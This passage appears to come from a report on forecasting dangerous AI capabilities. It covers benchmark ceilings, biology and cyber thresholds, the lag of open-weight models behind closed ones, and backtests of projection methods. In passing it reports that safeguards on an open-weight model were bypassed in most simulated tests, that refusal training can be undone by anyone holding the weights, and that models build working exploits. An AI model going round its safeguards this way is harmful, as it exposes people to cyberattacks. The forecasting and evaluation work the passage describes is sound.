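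OpenAI therefore recommended a newer suite, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

The best models had already scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so subtracting the 30% of tasks with faults from 100% does not give its ceiling. In 4.1% of tasks by the agents' count, or 9.4% by the engineers', the main fault was that the tests checked too little, which raises scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. Subtracting only the other faulty tasks gives a ceiling of 75 to 77%, which is still too low. Models must therefore have passed some tasks with unfair tests or misleading descriptions, perhaps through lucky guesses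 or memorised solutions. An auditor estimating the ceiling has to sort the faults by whether they raise or lower scores.

These audits take a lot of expert time, and outsiders can't audit suites that evaluators keep secret for safety reasons. A quicker check is to review only the tasks that every frontier model fails, since impossible tasks are likely to be among them. An analyst who can't do even that should publish the dates for several ceilings, as in the table above.

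### Biology after models passed the experts

Biology evaluators have often used expert performance as the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as a natural level for ruling out risk, on the assumption that novices with well below expert ability would not pose too much danger. On a hard test, this threshold can be far below the maximum score. Experts scored 38% on the UK AI Security Institute's biology question set and 48% on its chemistry set.

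That made it easy to date when models passed the biology experts, who scored about 38%. In 2022, models scored about 40% lower than the experts in relative terms, or roughly 23%. By 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts, or about 61%. If the first score dates from late 2022, a straight line between the two scores on the logit scale reaches 38% in early 2024, when the institute first saw a model beat the experts.

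Models passed the other thresholds soon afterwards. A model first beat experts on text questions about laboratory troubleshooting in mid-2024. Late that year, models began to write protocols that scored at least 5 out of 10 on the institute's feasibility scale, and laboratory staff confirmed that some of these protocols worked. In mid-2025, models overtook experts on troubleshooting questions with images, on which the experts had scored between 42% and 64%.

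The trial in which 153 novices did the laboratory work also took place in mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the whole sequence of steps, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Models had outscored the experts on several written tests by then, but access to them made no measurable difference to the completion rate.

Four and five successes are too few to show that the models had no effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, which would nearly double the success rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The UK institute reports that novices with access to a model in its own studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model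 more succeeded more often. It does not give results for a comparison group, and people who use a model more may also be more persistent.

If a model scores above the expert mark, its developer can no longer use the test to argue that the model is safe, but the score doesn't show that a novice with the model could make a weapon.

### How developers decided in 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model saturated many of the company's most concrete and objectively scored tests, and that its overall conclusion about risk "involves judgment calls". Anthropic also left out the chemical and biological tests that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5,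 had saturated.

| Card in 2026 | Model | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertain, strong safeguards applied | Not crossed |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, but a close call |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, by comparison with Mythos 5 |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |

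Scores on automated tests played a small part in the CB-2 decisions. In April, more than a dozen experts tried to plan an attack with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a median of 2 would be a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability. The sign of CB-2 ability would be a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, with a minimum of three. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. The experts found the model good at summarising research but poor at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones.

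Two months later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It concluded that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It released the general-access version, Claude Fable 5, with filters that block advanced biology research.

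Anthropic had also changed the definition. In April, CB-2 meant significantly helping attackers make weapons far more harmful than past catastrophes. By June, it meant replacing the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic explained in April that a literal reading of the old wording would have included many existing models. A forecast of when a model would reach CB-2 under the old wording therefore does not apply to the new one.

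Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with an earlier model, Mythos 5, and judged that Opus 5's chemical and biological risk was no higher. This method is quick, but any error in the decision about Mythos 5 carries over to Opus 5.

In September, Anthropic again relied mainly on people. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2 on a five-point scale, the same as Mythos Preview in April. Of the three chemistry experts, two rated it as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0. In a separate exercise, five biologists, each working with someone skilled in using language models, planned how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of the general biologists. Ratings from a few people can inform a decision, but an analyst cannot project a trend from a median that stays at 2.

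Autonomy tests had the same problem. Mythos Preview exceeded Anthropic's thresholds for top human performance on every task in its AI research suite. One of these tasks, speeding up a piece of code, has no maximum score, and the model made the code 399 times faster. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work. Without a maximum score, results can keep rising, but a threshold that models have already passed remains uninformative. Anthropic turned instead to the trend in its models' general ability, which it called a "highly noisy and backward-looking" measure, and to reports from its own staff. Zvi Mowshowitz complained after the Opus 5 card that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

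OpenAI's cyber warning about Astra rested partly on expert assessments and came 25 days before the company classified the model as Critical. A forecaster could therefore predict either when a developer can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold or when it decides that the model has. The first date usually comes earlier. It is also easier to project if it depends on a test score.

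### What each remedy does to the series

A harder suite leaves room for scores to rise, but it starts with no scores for older models. Evaluators have to run older models on it or link it to the old suite through models tested on both. Scores may also near the top of the new suite quickly. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so a team that tested a new model every two months would have collected only about five data points in that time.

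Long simulated tasks, such as the cyber ranges, come closer to measuring real danger, but they often give only one pass-or-fail result per model. Partial scores help, though models can reach the top of those too. On two long virology planning tasks, Anthropic set the threshold at 0.80. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.91, and Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, so the two models fell on opposite sides of the first task's threshold with a difference of 0.02.

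Studies with people measure what evaluators most want to know, but they produce data points slowly. Anthropic asked biologists to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA and counted errors that would ruin the procedure, out of 18 possible. The groups averaged 5.6 errors with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Each group had only 10 to 12 people, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three. Anthropic's threshold is fewer than 1.8 errors, or more than 90% avoided, so it is also near the end of its scale. A straight line from the Opus 4.6 result to the Mythos Preview result reaches the threshold about two months later, while a line from the Opus 4.5 result to the Mythos Preview result takes between eight and nine months.

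Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols without human help, and these averaged 4.0 errors. If the model alone does about as well as people using it, evaluators could test older models this way and lengthen the series without recruiting participants. They would first need to check this on more than one model.

Setting an early-warning level halfway up the scale lets evaluators keep every past score and puts the level where the curve is steep. On a test of designing RNA sequences that 57 people had also taken, Anthropic set one mark at the 75th percentile of the human scores and a higher one at the best human score. Mythos Preview passed the lower mark on both parts of the test but the higher mark on neither. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers also decide in advance on a score gain or a length of time that will trigger fuller testing.

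| Remedy | Points in the series | Main weakness for projection |
|---|---|---|
| Harder suite | Starts again unless evaluators rerun older models | May saturate within a year |
| Long simulated task | One per model, often zero at first | Success can arrive abruptly |
| Study with people | A few a year | Small groups give noisy results |
| Mid-scale warning level | Keeps the existing series | Needs an estimate of the time left after the warning |

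The time left after a warning also depends on the ceiling, though less than the date at which models reach a high score does. In the worked example, a warning level of 70% is four to five months away under all three ceilings. The model of real concern, one that can solve 90% of the sound tasks, would arrive 13 months after the warning if the ceiling is 100%, but only nine months after if it is 92%. A developer who needs a year to build safeguards would therefore have to set the warning below 70% or start building them before a model reaches that level.

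## Projecting how far open-weight models lag behind

A developer whose closed model crosses a capability threshold can filter its answers, monitor its users or withdraw it. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily undo training to refuse harmful requests. Forecasters therefore also need to project when an open-weight model will match the closed one, which they usually do by adding a lag to the projection for closed models.

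### Measuring the lag

The lag at a given level of ability is the time between a closed model first reaching that level and an open-weight model matching it. The score gap is the difference between the scores of the best closed and best open-weight models on a given day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) reports both for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, a gap of 9 points.

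An analyst can estimate the lag in four steps:

1. Put open-weight and closed models on one scale, with comparable elicitation for both.
2. List each level at which a closed model set a record, with the date.
3. Find when the open-weight models passed that level. The date usually falls between two releases, so the analyst interpolates, assuming steady progress from one to the next.
4. If no open-weight model has reached a level, record the time since the closed model reached it as a minimum.

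Suppose open-weight models released in months 3, 7 and 11 score 148, 152 and 157 on an ability scale, and it is now month 15.

| Closed model | Score | Released | Open-weight models passed this score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | Month 0 | Month 5 | 5 months |
| B | 154 | Month 4 | Month 8.6 | 4.6 months |
| C | 160 | Month 8 | Not yet | At least 7 months |
| D | 168 | Month 12 | Not yet | At least 3 months |

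Averaging only the two matched levels, A and B, gives a lag of 4.8 months. This excludes C and D, although C has already gone unmatched for longer than either A or B did. Even if an open-weight model matched C today, the average of A, B and C would be 5.5 months. Survival analysis offers formal ways to combine exact lags with minimums, and medical researchers use it for trials that end while some patients are still alive.

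Interpolation is good for comparing trends, but the interpolated points are not models that anyone can download. The first open-weight model to score at least 150 came out in month 7, and the first to score at least 154 came out in month 11, so the wait was seven months in both cases. This is longer than the interpolated lag, and it is the right figure for estimating how much time defenders had.

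The choice of dates matters just as much with real scores. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between the closed models GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is 8.4 months measured from GPT-5's release, 5 months measured from Gemini 3 Pro's, and 6.8 months when interpolated between the two.

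### Why a constant lag can mean a growing lead

If a quantity doubles every T months on the closed frontier, a lag of g months puts the best closed model ahead by a factor of

2^(g/T)

With cyber time horizons doubling every 4.7 months, AISI's estimate from February 2026, a six-month lag gives 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4. If the best open-weight model can handle two-hour tasks, the best closed model can handle tasks of nearly five hours. A faster trend widens the lead even if the lag stays the same:

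| Doubling time on the closed frontier | Lead at a 4-month lag | Lead at a 6-month lag | Lead at an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 times | 2.4 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 4 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |

Pass rates behave differently because they have a ceiling. Suppose open-weight models follow the same logistic curve as closed models, with a steepness of 0.25 per month, but six months later. The gap is 4 points when the closed model scores 5%, 32 points when it scores 50%, and 14 points when it scores 95%. The gap alone would make it seem that open-weight models fell behind and then began to catch up, though the lag was six months throughout.

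The gap in scores can also grow suddenly while the lag in time barely changes. When Kimi K2.6 came out, GPT-5.4 Pro was 6.1 points ahead of it on Epoch AI's index. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which was 7.8 points ahead, widening the gap by more than a quarter.

Two assessments of GLM-5.2's hacking skill are therefore closer than they sound. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. AISI put it four to seven months behind. Both can be true because horizons are doubling every few months.

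### Epoch AI's general estimate

Epoch AI uses a lenient rule to measure the lag on its index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, meaning that the open-weight model is ahead in at least 5% of bootstrap samples.

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, this gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The closed frontier has been gaining about 14 points a year, so it takes about seven months to gain 8 points. That is closer to the six-month lag, so a projection should probably start from six months.

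In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of three months for the period since January 2023, and a gap of about 7 points. The rise from three months to four is smaller than the effect of changing the rule, so it is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind.

An average also hides differences between capability levels. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* tracked scores on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4's ability. DeepSeek-R1, a capable open-weight reasoning model, came out four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up.

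### The lag in hacking skill

In July 2026, AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 narrow hacking tasks, each attempted five times. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the 32-step network attack "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

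V4-Pro's result on the network attack does not fit that range. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even at release, so V4-Pro's lag there is more than seven months. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few test networks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

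AISI warns that its results cover only cyber and don't support inferences about other skills. The results also don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time of testing, had not matched those two, so the lag at their level was at least about three months.

Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. Exploits are programs that use software flaws to break into systems. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a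 set of flaws in the Chrome browser, and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is well within sampling error, which suggests a lag of four to five months.

A broader measure gives a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's cyber scale combines many benchmarks, about fifteen in an earlier version. Six to seven months before August is the start of the year, before Claude Mythos Preview existed.

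A single benchmark can show no lag. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, but trailed both on ExploitBench.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
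| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Overall performance, from other organisations' data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Cyber time horizon | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Its own cyber tasks and networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Combined cyber benchmarks, GLM-5.3 only | 6 to 7 months |

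### What exists for biology

No one seems to have estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones in hazardous biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports the closest evidence, a score gap from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. On questions about tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

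Converting the 1.2-point gap into months requires knowing how fast closed models had been improving on that test. If they had gained two points a month, the lag would be under three weeks. But the best open-weight and closed models were all within five points of the estimated human expert score. If closed models had been at that level for a year, the same gap could reflect a lag of a year. The test also covers written answers, not laboratory work.

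Zhang also cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models lag by six months to a year. It probably comes from a study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier's general performance within a year. A forecaster who needs a lag for biology has to use one measured for something else, and should say so and give a wide range.

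### What could break a constant lag

Adding a constant lag to a closed-model projection assumes that open-weight progress will match every change in the pace of closed-model progress. Suppose both kinds of model have been doubling their time horizons every 4.7 months, with open-weight models six months behind. Closed models then speed up to a doubling every three months, and open-weight models don't. After a year, closed models will have gained four doublings. Open-weight models will need almost 25 months to reach that level, so the lag will be about 13 months instead of six.

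Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps open-weight developers keep pace. It depends on access to the stronger model, so the lag could grow if closed developers detected and blocked the practice or released fewer models. It may also copy some skills better than others. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on exploits, and The Decoder raised distillation as a possible explanation. Closed models might, for example, refuse to demonstrate hacking, which would leave little for others to copy.

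The leading open-weight models in these studies come from Chinese companies, and American export rules limit the chips those companies can buy. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a seventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. Using the central estimates from Ho and colleagues, having a seventh of the compute puts a developer about seven months behind if algorithms are equally good. Each further halving of compute would add two and a half months to the lag, and better access to chips would shorten it at the same rate.

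Developers may also stop publishing weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through an online service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. If Meta had released its weights, the general lag behind closed models that month would have been about two months instead of almost seven. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios.

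Closed developers can change the measured lag by holding models back. Suppose open-weight models match each closed model nine months after its developer first has it. If the developer waits three months before release, the measured lag is six months, and if it starts waiting five months, the measured lag falls to four, even though open-weight developers are no faster. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies very likely have much better models internally, and that Chinese companies use the delay to keep improving their benchmark scores.

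Tuning to public tests makes the lag of open-weight models look shorter than it is. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Filtering training data can lengthen the lag in a single skill. If a developer removed hazardous biology texts before training, the model could lag by six months in general and by much longer in biology. A capable attacker could then shorten the biology lag by training the model on such texts.

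### A warning period or an artefact

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same capabilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic used the months after it announced Claude Mythos Preview this way. According to Fasano and colleagues, the trusted defenders who received the model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

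The danger at the end of that period goes beyond test scores. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for about \$1,000 each. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests.

Low prices for open-weight models can shorten the warning time that their lag provides. On "The Last Ones", AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about \$85 with Claude Opus 4.5, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with \$85 could run V4-Pro 71 times, but the repeated runs would help only with steps that the model sometimes gets right.

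The measured lag can also be short because the test is too easy. Suppose closed models reached 95% on a 100-task suite a year ago and now score 97%, and an open-weight model has just scored 95%. The standard error is about 2 points, so the gap is not statistically significant, and a method that counts only significant differences gives a lag of zero. Counting from the day closed models first reached 95% gives a lag of 12 months.

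The remedy is to estimate the lag separately for easy and hard tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on short tasks and almost seven on the long attack. This suggests that the lag grows with difficulty, although the results cover only one model and few networks. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, where the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. An organisation that must fix its systems before attackers get these skills should still plan for a four-month lag, because many attacks need only the easier skills.

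## Testing a projection method on past benchmarks

A forecaster who adds a lag to a projection for closed models carries any error in that projection into the new forecast. A backtest, which runs the projection method on old data, gives some idea of how large the error is likely to be.

### The procedure

1. Pick a past date and keep only the scores that people could have seen by then.
2. Fit the method to those scores.
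3. Project the scores of the frontier models that came out in the following months.
4. Compare each projection with the actual score.
5. Move the date forward, add the newer scores and start again.

The comparison covers only frontier models because the projection predicts the best score at each date. A small model that scores below the record does not make the forecast wrong.

Analysts usually summarise the errors as a root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Errors of 3, 4 and 12 points give an RMSE of √((9 + 16 + 144) ÷ 3) = 7.5 points. Because the errors are squared, one large error can count for more than several small ones.

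An RMSE means little without something to compare it with. The simplest baseline is a "no change" forecast, which assumes that the current record will stand. Another is a straight line through past scores. A more complicated method is useful only if it has a lower RMSE than both.

Pimpale and colleagues published SWE-bench Verified scores for 17 models run with the same simple scaffold, enough for a small example. Five models set records: GPT-3.5 Turbo (5%), GPT-4 Turbo (17%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 (27%), its October update (33%) and o1 in December (34%). The table shows least-squares projections from those scores.

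| Data up to | Model to predict | No change | Straight line | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| June 2024 | o1 | 27% | 30% | 35% | 34% |
| October 2024 | o1 | 33% | 32% | 36% | 34% |
| RMSE (points) | | 5.6 | 4.0 | 1.2 | |

The logistic curve is clearly the most accurate overall, but "no change" comes closest on the last row, where the forecast reaches only two months ahead. Models rarely improve enough in that time for a good method to stand out, so the test windows should be about as long as the forecasts the analyst wants to make.

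The example also breaks the first rule, because OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and nobody could have had these scores in June. The dates are slightly off too, because Pimpale and colleagues tested an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo but dated it to the model's first release in November 2023. Information from after the freeze date makes a method look better than it would have performed in use.

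### Six methods on six benchmarks

Pimpale and colleagues chose their forecasting method by running a larger backtest on 38 open-weight models from March 2023 to September 2024. The backtest used six benchmarks from a public leaderboard, covering instruction following, reasoning, hard maths and expert-level science questions. None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous skill.

Their two simplest methods fit a logistic curve directly to benchmark scores, against either release date or the scaled compute used in pre-training. The other four methods take two steps:

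z = c × x + d

y = σ(e × z + f)

Here x is the date or the logarithm of compute, z is a general measure of ability, y is the benchmark score and σ is the logistic function. The measure of ability is either the first principal component of the benchmark scores or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. The straight line is fitted to frontier models only, while the logistic curve is fitted to all models.

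Suppose the best model has an Elo rating of 1,300 and the record rises by 80 points a year. Suppose also that models rated 1,300 score 12% on a benchmark and models rated 1,350 score 27%, a difference of one logit. In a year, the best model will be rated 1,380. The 80-point gain adds 1.6 logits to its score, so the forecast is 40%.

Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and tested it on the next, then fitted it to the two oldest and tested it on the third, and so on. These are the average errors for frontier models, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points:

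| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the first principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The two-step methods that start from release date did best. But when Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, not only frontier ones, date had the largest error (0.146), compared with 0.102 for compute, 0.080 for Elo and 0.068 for the principal component. This is probably because developers keep releasing small, weak models. Among frontier models, date works better because it reflects both growth in compute and improvements in algorithms.

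The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. Some of the test windows were only two months long, and few models set records in them, so one or two bad projections could produce a figure like 0.197. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that their backtest provides little evidence about longer periods. The Elo results may also benefit from hindsight, because the published data contain a single rating for each model, which probably includes votes cast after the freeze dates.

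Pimpale and colleagues did not test a "no change" forecast. A rough calculation from their published scores, assuming three test groups of nine models, puts its error between 0.06 and 0.12, depending on how the errors are averaged. The best of the six methods had an error of 0.082, which is within that range, so the backtest doesn't show that any of them beats an assumption of no progress over two or three months. It could hardly have shown this, for the same reason that "no change" did best in the last row of the SWE-bench example.

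### What happened to their forecasts for 2026

For their forecasts, published in February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from date, then benchmark scores from Elo. This method had come second in the backtest, but they chose it because almost every frontier model has a public Elo rating. The low-elicitation forecast uses only scores from their simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast adds the best public results. In the table, the target is 90% for the first two benchmarks and 1, the level of a human expert, for RE-Bench. The target dates are from the high-elicitation forecast, except for RE-Bench, which has only a low-elicitation forecast.

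| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 (low, high) | Best published score by then | Forecast date for the target (95% interval) | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54%, 87% | 80.9% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | April 2026 |
| Cybench | 55%, 66% | 82% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | February 2026, on 37 of 40 tasks |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13, on 5 of 7 tasks | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) | By the end of 2025 |

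On SWE-bench Verified, the high forecast was six points too high for January, but it predicted that models would pass 90% only a month before Claude Mythos Preview did so, with 93.9%. The forecast did well, although OpenAI's audit found that models had seen some of the solutions in training, which may have raised the later scores.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% on Cybench in November 2025, 16 points above the high forecast of 66% for January 2026. A logistic curve through that forecast and the high forecast of 90% for December 2026 reaches 82% around July 2026, about seven months after the model did.

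The size of the miss depends on which of Anthropic's scores for Claude Opus 4.5 one uses. Besides the 82% on 39 challenges and the later 89% on 35, Anthropic reported 79% in February 2026, in a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, which it had run on 37. When it published the 89%, Anthropic said it had found grading errors that marked successful answers as wrong, so the smaller set of challenges is not the only reason for the rise. Even with the lowest score and the three missing challenges counted as failures, Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored 73%, still above the forecast.

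The result for the 90% date is less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 93% on 37 of the 40 challenges in February 2026, and Anthropic declared the suite saturated. So the projected date was probably ten months too late, with the actual date just outside the 95% interval. But nobody has shown this on all 40 challenges, and if the model had failed the other three, its score on the full suite would have been 86%.

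Better tools may partly explain why the forecasts missed on Cybench. Anthropic gave its models standard hacking software, such as Metasploit and Ghidra, while Pimpale and colleagues deliberately kept their scaffold simple, so even the high forecast was probably based on weak elicitation.

The low forecasts are hard to score because nobody seems to have run the same simple scaffold on models from late 2025. The closest figure is the 55% that TakeOverBench lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. That equals the low Cybench forecast for January 2026, but TakeOverBench does not say which scaffold was used.

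This table shows how far the low forecasts differed from simpler ones. Its first three rows are calculated from the record scores that Pimpale and colleagues measured with their scaffold.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | Cybench, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 34% | 20% |
| Straight line | 44% | 22% |
| Logistic curve against date | 57% | 30% |
| Two-step forecast, as published | 54% | 55% |

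On SWE-bench Verified, the two-step method gave almost the same forecast as a single logistic curve. On Cybench, it forecast a much higher score than the single curve did, and was much closer to the actual result. In spring 2025, the best score on Princeton University's *Cybench Leaderboard* was still 25%, so a check at that point would have wrongly suggested that the forecast of 55% by January was too optimistic.

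Pimpale and colleagues thought their forecasts might be too low because almost all their data came from models trained before developers turned to reasoning models. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, their summary of the work, some of them called the estimates too conservative.

### A projection from September 2024

The projection that Ho and colleagues made from September 2024 also fell slightly short once reasoning models arrived. But it tests the method from only one date, which they chose because it was especially unfavourable. To learn the typical error, an analyst would repeat the test from every quarter since 2023 and report all the results.

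Ability scales need extra care in a backtest, because new scores change the estimates for old models. If an analyst fits the scale to all the data and then hides the recent models, the hidden scores still affect the older estimates. Anthropic avoided this problem when it tested its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index by refitting the scale at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out.

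Ho and colleagues' pace of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year on Epoch AI's index. Projecting that pace from GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025 gives 164 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra reached 167. The difference is about two and a half months of progress and no larger than the change in o3's value between two editions of the index, so the projection has held up well for a year.

### How human forecasters did in 2025

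A fitted curve can also be compared with human judgement. Epoch AI reviewed the results of a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The "early 2025" scores include OpenAI's o3 where its results were already out.

| Benchmark | Best score, early 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
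|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecaster was seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench, almost the same errors as Pimpale and colleagues made. A forecast of no change would have missed by nine points on SWE-bench Verified, so the forecasters' judgement added little there. On Cybench, it would have missed by 47 points.

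Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the miss on Cybench, based on the forecasters' written explanations. Some forecasters relied on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend. Many also thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Forecasters should therefore predict what models will be able to do separately from what their developers will report.

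The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels, which is closer to what safety planners care about. The median forecaster put the chance at 60% for cyber, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and what happened, is 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. Three related decisions by one company are a weak test. The largest error was on weapons, where many forecasters had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. Epoch AI notes that this fits an earlier study, in which biology experts and people with strong forecasting records badly underestimated such help.

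### What old benchmarks can teach about dangerous skills

Backtests need long series of scores, which exist only for suites where models make progress and people keep reporting the results. Suites where models stay near zero attract little attention, so the available series mostly show rising scores. A method that always predicts a steady rise will look good on these series but could still fail on the hardest dangerous tasks, such as the elite level of FrontierCyber, where GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 0%.

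Scoring a projection only on frontier models can also hide benchmarks where progress has stalled. On MuSR, one of the six benchmarks in Pimpale and colleagues' test, a model from January 2024 scored 51% and none of the later ones beat it. A method that projected a rise on MuSR would not have been penalized, because there were no new records to score it against. Comparing the projected record with the actual one on fixed dates as well, such as the end of each quarter, would fix this.

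Missing results can also hide the fastest progress. The January 2026 forecast was for a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 60% interval of about 15 to 40 hours. In February, the forecaster raised the guess to more than 100 hours, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. But METR's suite is unreliable above 16 hours, so if the new guess is right, METR may have no measurement precise enough to score either forecast. A record of past errors that leaves out such cases will make progress look slower than it was.

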